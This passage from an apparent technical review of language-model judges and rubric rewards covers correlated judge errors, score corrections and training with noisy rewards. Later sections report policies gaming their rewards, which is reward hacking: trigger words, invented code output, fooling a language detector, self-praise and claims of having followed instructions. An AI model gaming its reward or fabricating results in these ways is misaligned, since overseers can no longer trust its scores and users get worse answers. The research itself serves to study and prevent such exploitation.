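A second judge can correct an error only if it does not make the same one. Peng and colleagues report that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. Rao and Callison-Burch found that three language models repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors and 86.5% of the Decider's. The two studies' percentages measure different things, so they do not necessarily conflict.

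Peng and colleagues do not give their formula for overlap. If it is the number of errors two judges share divided by the number that at least one of them makes, then two judges with equally many errors and an overlap of $s$ each repeat a fraction $2s/(1+s)$ of the other's errors. This conversion makes the two studies' figures roughly comparable.

| Errors examined | Kind of verdict | Repeated by another judge | Expected if errors were independent |
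|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading judges, all errors on reports (Peng and colleagues) | yes or no | about 28% | about 7% |
| Three leading judges, all errors on coding records (Peng and colleagues) | yes or no | about 34% | about 13% |
| Decider, most confident errors on HealthBench (Rao and Callison-Burch) | yes or no | 44.4% | 24.8% |
| Decider, most confident errors on seven other datasets (Rao and Callison-Burch) | mostly ratings | 86.5% | 47.9% |
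| Jev, most confident errors on the same seven datasets (Rao and Callison-Burch) | mostly ratings | 96.0% | 50.3% |

The expected figures for the first two rows are the judges' average error rates, estimated from their balanced accuracy. Even the "low" overlap in RuVerBench is therefore well above what independent errors would produce.

Much of the remaining difference comes from how the studies selected cases. Peng and colleagues counted every error, while Rao and Callison-Burch took only the 12 most confident errors from each of the seven datasets. Other judges were most likely to repeat Jev's errors when Jev was confident.

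The labels also differ, since RuVerBench's are settled while Rao and Callison-Burch mostly used rounded averages of human ratings. In the datasets with several raters, the raters had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors, so some of these "errors" may be defensible ratings. The HealthBench figure of 44.4% is a better guide to yes-or-no rubrics than 86.5% or 96.0%, though physicians often disagree in HealthBench too.

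### What a panel can correct

Shared errors reduce the value of each extra vote. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) expresses this as an effective number of judges, $n/(1+(n-1)\bar\rho)$, where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. The same correction applies to several verdicts on one answer.

Five small open-weight models, each run with two prompts, judged pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The average correlation between these ten judges was 0.21, so together they gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. For the leading proprietary models GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, which made the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, even though they came from different companies. The correlation between a leading proprietary judge and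 a small open-weight one was only 0.07.

A more independent panel is not always more accurate. The vote of those three proprietary judges was right on 93.3% of pairs, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of six proprietary and five open-weight judges. On a second dataset, on answer safety, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%). Weak judges make different mistakes partly because they make so many, and they can outvote a correct judge. These results come from comparing answers and may not hold for grading against rubric criteria.

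Even in a large panel, every judge can be wrong about the same item. In a different classification task, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items (51 in all). If their errors had been independent, less than one such case would be expected.

Peng and colleagues did not test a panel of their three leading judges. On research reports, the converted overlap implies that a majority vote would be wrong on roughly 2% to 6% of criteria, depending on how many mistakes all three share. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone is wrong on about 5%, so the vote could be clearly better or slightly worse. On coding records, GPT-5.4 is the most accurate of the three, but the other two are lenient and could outvote it whenever both overlooked a missing step.

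Rao and Callison-Burch tested panels of judges that vote and found none significantly better than its best member. A panel seems more useful against a bias specific to one judge. In Pombal and colleagues' test on instruction-following criteria, a vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference without lowering accuracy, though some self-preference remained.

### Passing uncertain verdicts to a second judge

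In a cascade, a cheap judge grades everything and a second judge regrades only the verdicts on which the first was uncertain. The first judge's confident errors therefore remain. The cascade can be more accurate than the second judge alone only if the first judge is confident and right on some cases that the second would get wrong.

Such cases were rare in Rao and Callison-Burch's data. With Jev as the first judge, the best cascade was only 1.5 points more accurate than the best single judge, about the same gain as with the Decider. On six of nine datasets, the cascade was less accurate, by 0.1 to 7.3 points. Using a more expensive model from the same companies as the second judge did not solve the problem. On seven datasets, though, a cascade matched the best language model for less than half its cost.

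The lower overlap in RuVerBench suggests that a cascade could help more on yes-or-no criteria with settled labels, but neither study tested a cascade on such criteria. A developer can test this by running both judges on the labelled sample and counting how many of the first judge's errors the second corrects and how many of the first judge's correct verdicts it overturns. Once the cascade is in use, people should also check a random sample of its confident verdicts, because reviewing only the uncertain ones would miss errors that both judges make confidently.

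## How a judge's errors distort scores and rewards

Developers usually average a judge's verdicts into a model's benchmark score or the reward for one answer. Some errors cancel in the average. The false-positive rate (FPR) and Youden's J, which is the true-positive rate (TPR) minus the FPR, describe the remaining distortion.

Let $g$ be 1 if an answer truly meets a criterion and 0 if it does not. If nothing else about the answer affects the judge's error rates, the expected verdict is TPR when $g$ is 1 and FPR when $g$ is 0, or

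$$\mathbb{E}[\text{verdict}] = \text{FPR} + J\,g$$

The errors therefore add a constant to every score and shrink the real differences between answers, multiplying them by $J$. The same line describes a whole rubric score if all the weights are positive and every criterion has the same error rates. For criteria that describe faults, the slope is still $J$, but the constant is $1-\text{TPR}$ because an answer gains points when the judge overlooks a fault.

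### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.30 marks 80% of a model's criteria as met. If the true share is $\theta$, then the observed share is $p = \text{FPR} + J\theta$, and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p-\text{FPR}}{J} = \frac{0.80-0.30}{0.65} \approx 0.77$$

The size of the correction depends on the model's true pass rate. This judge would give a model with a true pass rate of 0.40 a score of 0.56, and a model with a true pass rate of 0.95 a score of 0.92. Because it overrates weak models and slightly underrates very strong ones, a true lead of 10 points shrinks to 6.5.

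Epidemiologists use this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with both rates estimated from a labelled sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the same linear relation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether points from different reviewers of a paper were similar. Among labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, so $J$ was 0.84. The researchers used these rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs, which assumes that the rates are the same for all of them.

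### When the correction fails

The correction can add more error than it removes, because the two rates are only estimates. If $n_1$ met and $n_0$ unmet labels supply the rates, and $n$ further verdicts supply $p$, the standard error of the corrected pass rate is about

$$\frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\theta^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1}+(1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}}$$

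In the example above, 140 met labels, 60 unmet labels and 2,000 further verdicts give the corrected score a standard error of 3.3 points. The raw score of 0.80 is typically off by 3.2 points, almost all of it bias, so correcting it does not reduce the error. More labels or a better judge would make the corrected score more precise, since its error grows as $J$ shrinks.

Comparing two models is riskier because the judge may have different error rates on their answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used Mistral Large and the open-weight Gemma 4 31B to judge two smaller models' answers to questions with known solutions. The table shows $J$ for each combination of judge and model.

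| Subject | Judge | Gemma 3 12B's answers | Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at telling Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Gemma 4's preference for its own family can't be the main reason, because Mistral Large showed a similar gap. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with a single set of error rates, one comparison ranked the worse model higher with high confidence.

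In an invented example, model A truly passes 70% of the time and model B 65%. The judge's TPR is 0.95 for both, but its FPR is 0.20 on A's answers and 0.40 on B's. The raw scores are 0.725 for A and 0.758 for B, so B appears to lead by about 3 points. Correcting both scores with A's error rates gives 0.70 and 0.74, which widens B's false lead to about 4 points.

The remedy is to label a sample of each model's answers. Those labels can supply separate error rates, or they can be used in a method called PPI++, which does not divide by $J$:

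$$\hat\theta = \bar{y}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}}-\hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

PPI++ starts from the true pass rate in the labelled sample, then adjusts for how much higher or lower the judge scored the full set than that sample. The adjustment is multiplied by a factor $\lambda$, chosen to reduce the variance. When the judge is uninformative, $\lambda$ approaches zero and the estimate depends only on the labels. In Fiedler's simulations, the 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true difference between the two models about 95% of the time, even when $J$ was low. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of rates made the comparison worse than using the raw scores when $J$ differed enough between the models.

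### How often the better answer scores higher

The reward for an answer can't average over thousands of verdicts, because each answer has only a handful of criteria. For example, suppose a rubric has eight equally weighted criteria, and one answer meets six of them while another answer to the same question meets five. This example assumes that the judge's errors are independent.

With a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.50, the judge marks an average of $6(0.95)+2(0.50)=6.70$ criteria as met for the better answer and $5(0.95)+3(0.50)=6.25$ for the other. The expected gap is 0.45, which is $J$ times the true gap of one criterion.

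Each verdict on a met criterion has a variance of $0.95\times0.05=0.0475$, and each verdict on an unmet one has a variance of $0.50\times0.50=0.25$. The two answers have 11 met and 5 unmet criteria between them, so the variance of the gap is $11(0.0475)+5(0.25)=1.77$ and its standard deviation is 1.33. If the gap is roughly normally distributed, the better answer scores higher with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.45}{1.33}\right)=\Phi(0.34)\approx 0.63$$

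where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Lowering the FPR to 0.10 raises the expected gap to 0.85 and cuts the standard deviation to 0.99, which gives $\Phi(0.86)\approx0.81$.

The normal approximation treats scores as continuous and in effect splits ties evenly. Counting every possible combination of verdicts separates the ties:

| Judge | Better answer ahead | Tied | Worse answer ahead |
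|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 0.95, FPR 0.50 | 49% | 28% | 23% |
| TPR 0.95, FPR 0.10 | 67% | 25% | 8% |

The lenient judge puts the worse answer ahead about three times as often as the stricter one. It does better when the answers differ more. If the second answer met only three criteria, the lenient judge would put the better answer ahead 82% of the time and the stricter one 99%, according to the normal approximation. A weak judge may therefore be adequate while a policy's answers vary widely, but too unreliable once they are all of similar quality.

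### Whether training moves in the right direction

Training can still succeed when a judge often ranks two answers in the wrong order, because the policy learns from many comparisons. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived the outcome of GRPO training with such a judge. In their model, an answer is either good or bad, the reward is a single verdict of 0 or 1, and $q$ is the probability that the policy writes a bad answer.

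By the linear model, good answers earn $J$ more than bad ones on average. GRPO's normalisation removes the constant FPR and leaves good answers with an average advantage over bad ones of $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest case, with one way of being right and one of being wrong, the probability of a bad answer changes at the rate

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,q^2(1-q)^2$$

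where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ sets the direction. Bad answers die out if $J$ is above zero and take over if it is below zero. At exactly zero the policy only drifts. A smaller positive $J$ slows learning without changing where it ends, and Rad and colleagues estimate that a judge with a $J$ of 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one.

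They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with randomly falsified test results. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows averages over five runs of 1,410 steps each.

| TPR | FPR | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
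| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction matched the prediction in every case, and a $J$ only slightly below zero destroyed almost all of the model's ability. The runs were too short to show whether noisy training eventually catches up with clean training. Of the two judges with a $J$ of 0.3, the one that made only false positives led to worse training results. This may be partly because $\sigma$ is smaller when a judge accepts few answers, which makes each reward count for more early in training.

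The sharp boundary at zero assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is good, that the policy already produces some good answers, and that updates are small and follow their expected direction. It also assumes no penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. GRPO often includes such a penalty, and training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. In that case, a judge with a lower $J$ leaves the policy permanently closer to its starting point, so, as Gupta and Joshi point out, longer training alone may not make up for the judge's errors.

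A rubric reward also breaks the assumption of a single verdict, because an answer can meet some criteria and miss others. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$ and the judge's rates on it are $\text{FPR}_k$ and $J_k$, the expected reward is proportional to

$$\sum_k w_k\,\text{FPR}_k + \sum_k w_k J_k\, g_k$$

The policy therefore learns as if each weight were $w_kJ_k$. A criterion worth 5 points with a $J$ of 0.2 has less influence than one worth 2 points with a $J$ of 0.9. If $J$ is negative on one criterion, training discourages the policy from meeting it, even when the judge's overall $J$ looks acceptable.

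### Training with random errors

Other researchers have injected random errors to see how much error a policy can tolerate. These experiments used mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, so none of them measures how much error is tolerable from a rubric judge.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of questions. With 40% of questions reversed, which corresponds to a $J$ of 0.2, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when none were reversed. With 50% reversed, which corresponds to a $J$ of zero, training failed.

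Llama-3.1-8B was much less tolerant, and its accuracy fell to zero when rewards were reversed for 30% of questions. The linear model predicts only slower learning at that rate, because $J$ is still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning. Their training method may have contributed, because it did not compare answers within a group. When a weak model gets every answer to a question wrong, reversing the rewards under their method credits all the wrong answers, whereas GRPO would give them all an advantage of zero.

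Qwen's tolerance of noisy rewards may also have more to do with Qwen than with the rewards. When Lv and colleagues rewarded only phrases such as "first, I need to" and never checked the answer, the model still peaked at 70.21%. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from abilities the model already had. A policy that has to learn something new from its rewards might tolerate far less noise.

Random errors do more harm when they differ between answers to the same question. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained two models on short programming problems. Each problem had three tests, which they compare to the criteria in a rubric. They reversed 10% of the test results in four ways and recorded the best validation score in each run.

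| What was reversed together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Every result for a problem | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for all answers to a problem | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests, for one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single test results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors in single answers or single results lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.6 points, while errors shared by all answers to a problem lowered it by at most 1.4. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain because most settings had only one or two runs and there were only 90 validation problems.

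The way GRPO calculates advantages helps explain the difference. Reversing every result for a problem flips the sign of each advantage. If this happens to 10% of groups, the other 90% still have correct advantages, and the average signal is 80% of its normal strength. If errors instead happen independently in 10% of answers, a group of eight has a 57% chance of containing at least one wrong reward, which can change the order of the answers without reversing it.

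Lv and colleagues argued that errors in single answers would only slow learning, but they reported no test of this. Plesner and colleagues' results, which point the other way, are better evidence, although their training runs were limited in length and might have caught up if continued.

If rubric judges behave the same way, misreading a criterion for every answer may do less harm than making errors that vary from one answer to the next. However, Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the policy saw a problem. A real judge is likely to misread the same criterion every time, so its errors would not average out over training.

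### Errors that an answer can trigger

In the linear model, the judge's error rates are fixed. But if some feature of an answer causes the judge to err, the policy can learn to produce that feature, and the error rates will then change.

Suppose a policy answers 20% of questions correctly, and the judge is perfect except that it accepts any answer containing a certain word. If 2% of answers contain the word, the FPR is about 2% and $J$ is about 0.98. But an answer with the word always receives a reward of 1, while an answer without it receives 0.20 on average. Training therefore makes the word more common, and once every answer contains it, the FPR is 1 and $J$ is 0.

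*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) tested such errors by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because the correct answers were known, the researchers could build a specific flaw into the checker and measure the policy's true accuracy throughout training. Random errors at moderate rates only delayed learning, but the effect of false positives that the policy could trigger depended on which behavior the trigger encouraged.

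When the checker accepted anything containing "Certainly", the model opened with that word and mostly went on to reason correctly. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy stopped improving early, at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. When the accepted word was "python", the model wrote code it couldn't run and invented the output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to whether answers containing the trigger are truly better or worse than average. They trained OLMo3-7B with many three-token triggers. Common triggers led to collapse when they appeared mostly in worse answers and to a plateau when they appeared mostly in better ones. Rare triggers found in worse answers usually disappeared, because the policy was also learning to answer correctly and wrote those worse answers less and less.

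A checker with a lower initial error rate can train a worse policy. One checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the true value on either side, and accuracy reached a plateau. Another accepted them on only one side. It made fewer mistakes at the start, so its $J$ measured before training would have been higher, but it trained a worse policy, probably because it taught the model to aim consistently too high or too low.

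False negatives were less harmful, because a policy earns nothing by triggering them and can learn to avoid them. One checker rejected every answer in English, and at first almost all answers were in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that fooled the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic. A rubric judge that requires particular wording might likewise teach the policy to use that wording without preventing it from learning the content.

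An error can also recur without the policy exploiting it. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on 250 problems whose original tests consistently accept some wrong programs. This inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But after 400 steps, the model scored only 0.20 points lower on new problems than one trained with much more thorough tests, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs had not grown. The mistakes were specific to individual problems, and the untrained models already made them, so there may have been no general way to exploit the tests for the model to learn.

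Rubric judges may be more exposed than such tests. A judge that accepts a vague mention in place of a specific statement is likely to do so for many questions, so a policy could learn a single habit that earns reward on all of them. Egashira and colleagues did not test rubrics, and their triggers were far simpler than this one.

### Accurate judges that give no signal

If all the answers to a question get the same reward, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. This happens even with a perfect judge when the answers are equally good. If each answer has a 95% chance of meeting a rubric's only criterion, all the answers get the same verdict 81% of the time in a group of four and 44% of the time in a group of sixteen.

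A judge can have a high $J$ and still never distinguish between answers to the same question. Suppose half the criteria are easy, each met by 15 of every 16 answers, and half are hard, each met by only 1 in 16. A judge that ignores the answers and marks every easy criterion as met and every hard one as not met has a TPR of 0.94, an FPR of 0.06 and a $J$ of 0.88, but it gives every answer to a question the same reward. To detect this, a developer has to measure $J$ separately for each criterion, on several answers to the same question.

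Weaker judges may also give less varied scores. Lv and colleagues trained three reward models, which score a whole answer without a rubric, to predict which of two answers people had found more helpful. Their accuracies were 85%, 75% and 65%, and the variances of their scores were 0.194, 0.116 and 0.067. The policy trained with the most accurate model was about as good as the policy trained with the second, with a net win rate of 4% against it, but had a net win rate of 25% against the policy trained with the third. Because accuracy and variance fell together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the third policy's worse performance.

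If the scores barely vary at all, noise may drive the training, as it may have done with the saturated 8B probe.

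## What happened when models were trained against weak and strong judges

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with two real rubric judges instead of injecting errors into a program's checks. Their panel of three stronger models graded the same answers to measure how much of the reward was justified.

### Four runs with two judges

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained in four runs, two on medical questions and two on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub and had been generated automatically from reference answers. In each subject, GPT-4o-mini provided the rewards for one run and GPT-OSS-120B for the other, with all other settings the same.

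GPT-4o-mini, a proprietary model, was the weak judge because it had agreed with the panel much less often than the strong judge, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Two judges are too few to show that open-weight models are better in general, but a developer who chose between these two by favoring proprietary models would have picked the worse judge.

Every 25 training steps, the policy answered a fixed set of 300 test questions, and both the training judge and the panel graded the answers. A criterion counted as met in the panel's score only if all three models accepted it.

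### The exploitation rate

As the policy learns, the training judge starts to accept criteria that it rejected 25 steps earlier. Some of this new credit reflects better answers and some reflects mistakes by the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues define the exploitation rate as the share of new credit, by weight, that all three panel models reject. For criterion $k$ of question $i$, with weight $w_{ik}$, let $N_{ik}$ be 1 if the credit is new and $U_{ik}$ be 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Then

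$$\text{Exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}\,U_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}}$$

An invented example for the burn question shows how this works.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge at step 100 | Judge at step 125 | Panel models that accept it at step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 5 | met | met | 3 |
| Names a specific sign that calls for medical care | 4 | not met | met | 0 |
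| Says to cover the burn with a clean, non-stick covering | 3 | not met | met | 3 |
| Says to remove rings or other tight items | 2 | not met | met | 1 |
| Warns against putting butter or ice on the burn | 6 | not met | not met | 0 |

Three criteria are newly credited, with a total weight of 9. The whole panel rejects only the criterion about medical care, which has a weight of 4, so the exploitation rate is 4/9, or 44%. Two of the three panel models also reject the criterion about rings, which has a weight of 2. If a majority were enough, the rate would be 6/9, or 67%. The measure counts only credit that all three models reject, so it is a cautious estimate as long as their unanimous rejections are correct.

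A single exploitation rate is hard to interpret. Any judge makes mistakes, so the rate would be above zero even if the policy had learned nothing about the judge's weaknesses. The rate can also rise without any increase in wrong credit. With equal weights, the rate is 40% if 20 of 50 new credits are wrong early in training, and it rises to 67% if the policy later makes fewer real gains and 20 of 30 are wrong. The exploitation rate therefore needs to be read together with the scores.

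### What the two judges taught

| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini's rate started higher in science, which fits its higher false-positive rate there. By the end of both its runs, most of the new credit it gave went to criteria the whole panel rejected.

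In the runs with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, its scores rose much more than the panel's and were still at or near their peak when training ended. The panel's score in the medical run rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. In the science run it rose from 0.302 to 0.357 and then levelled off. If GPT-4o-mini's error rates had stayed fixed, its scores would have risen by less than the panel's, because fixed error rates shrink real differences. It must have begun to accept more unmet criteria or to reject fewer met ones, and the rising exploitation rate suggests that it accepted more unmet ones. In the runs with GPT-OSS-120B, the judge's scores stayed close to the panel's.

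Larger policies had the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on the 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. These policies earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

HealthBench provides a check that uses different questions, rubrics written by physicians, and a different grader, GPT-4.1. The table shows scores on 1,000 HealthBench conversations after the two medical training runs.

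| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The choice of judge made no difference at first. With GPT-4o-mini, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain (25% according to the paper's text, but 19% when calculated from its published scores). With GPT-OSS-120B, the score rose until step 350 and then held roughly steady, and its final gain was about 60% larger than with GPT-4o-mini.

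Training against GPT-4o-mini still improved the policy, both on HealthBench and by the panel's score. However, the policy improved less than it did with the stronger judge, and many training steps had no effect or made it slightly worse. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain, but the same pattern appeared in both subjects and at all three policy sizes.

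### When the rubric leaves out what matters

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric doesn't cover that answer's flaws. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on 500 medical questions by comparing the untrained model's answers with those of the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. When the three panel models graded with the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. When they compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

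Without the rubric, the panel models also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

This may be because nearly all of the rubrics' weight rewards an answer for including something, and half of the total is for stating particular facts. Only 3.6% of the weight is for being correct, and only 5.0% is for avoiding something, such as inventing eligibility rules. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble.

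The policy improved on criteria about including content, which carried most of the weight. The share of these criteria met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria about avoiding faults fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety advice, such as telling the user to see a doctor, where the share rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. A stock sentence at the end of an answer can satisfy many of these safety criteria. The average answer also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

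The 78.4% figure probably overstates how much worse the answers became, because the instructions for grading without the rubric favored shorter answers. They told the judges to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness also counted errors, with the lowest mark for five or more, so a longer answer would score lower even with the same share of false claims. This may be roughly what happened, since answers that met more of the criteria about including content contained more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of false claims hardly changed (−0.01).

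A patient may still be worse off reading three false statements than one, and the judges also gave the longer answers lower relevance scores. But nobody asked patients or doctors which answers they preferred, so it is unclear how many would choose the untrained model.

A stronger judge reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 points with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. The science run with GPT-OSS-120B came closest to parity, but the trained policy still won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

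On HealthBench questions, the overall rating of the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B fell by only 0.24, and its answers also grew less, to 1.7 times their original length. HealthBench's rubrics give more weight to avoiding faults (22.5%), but the policy was trained on RubricHub's rubrics, so the smaller drop in rating is not evidence that rubrics like HealthBench's train better models.

Gupta and Joshi describe two other experiments with faulty rubrics. In Gunjal and colleagues' study, a policy trained with rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0 on HealthBench, compared with 35.9 when the rubrics were written with one. In another study, reversing the meaning of the criteria cut the trained model's score from 23.4 to 2.9. Leaving criteria out lowered the score more gradually, because an incomplete rubric still mostly rewards better answers. Reversed criteria have the same effect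 as a judge with a negative $J$.

### Biases planted in a judge

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by adding one known bias at a time. The open-weight Qwen3.5-27B first graded each answer against its rubric, which gave a clean score. It then checked the answer for one irrelevant feature, and the reward was

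$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a particular layout.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two tasks, following instructions and answering HealthBench questions. They counted exploitation as starting at the step where the reward had diverged from the clean score and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. The table's last column gives the trained model's benchmark score, from IFBench for instruction following and HealthBench for medical questions.

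| Task | Planted bias | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio early in training | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Blessings | never | | |
| Medicine | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Medicine | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
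| Medicine | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Medicine | Layout | never | | |

For comparison, the untrained model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a planted bias raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4.

The policy exploited six of the eight biases. The odds ratio helps explain how soon it exploited each one. This ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation had begun. A ratio near 1 means the feature was about equally common in both, and a ratio of 0.5 means it appeared mostly in unsuccessful answers. When good answers already contain the feature, training for quality also makes the feature more common, and the policy soon receives the bonus often enough to learn to exploit it. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers, so the policy took much longer to learn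 to exploit it. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but the relationship also held in further runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy did not exploit the other two biases because the features were rare in those tasks, and that it might have found them in a longer run. There are more occasions to wish someone well in medical answers than in instruction-following tasks.

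Once exploitation began, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in five of the six cases. The exception was the layout, which was hard for Qwen3-4B to produce. When the researchers asked for each feature directly, the model produced the layout in 66% of attempts and the other features in at least 95%.

The biases that took longest to appear did the most damage. On both tasks, self-praise left the policy well below the untrained model, after more than 450 steps without visible trouble. A short test run would not have revealed the problem, and another judge might not have detected it either. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers, the policy trained on instructions with the self-praise bias scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model (10.3) and two points above the policy trained without a bias (8.5).

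A bonus of 0.5 is large, since the researchers counted any clean score above 0.5 as a success. Natural biases may be weaker and take longer to exploit. But self-praise can also raise the reward when nobody has planted a bias. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) trained a policy with Rubric-ARM-8B, a rubric judge with 8 billion parameters. After training, 56 of the policy's 541 answers on the instruction-following test IFEval contained an explicit claim to have followed the instructions, compared with 1 before. Its average score on IFEval fell from 77.0 to 73.8, and its accuracy on another instruction-following test, MulDimIF, fell from 51.7 to 39.3. Its score on Arena-Hard rose by 9.1 points, but most of that gain disappeared after a correction for style.

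### Judges that reason before they score

A judge that reasons before giving a score might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with judges that rated whole answers from 0 to 9, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others wrote out their reasoning first, and most of those had learned to reason by imitating GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning.

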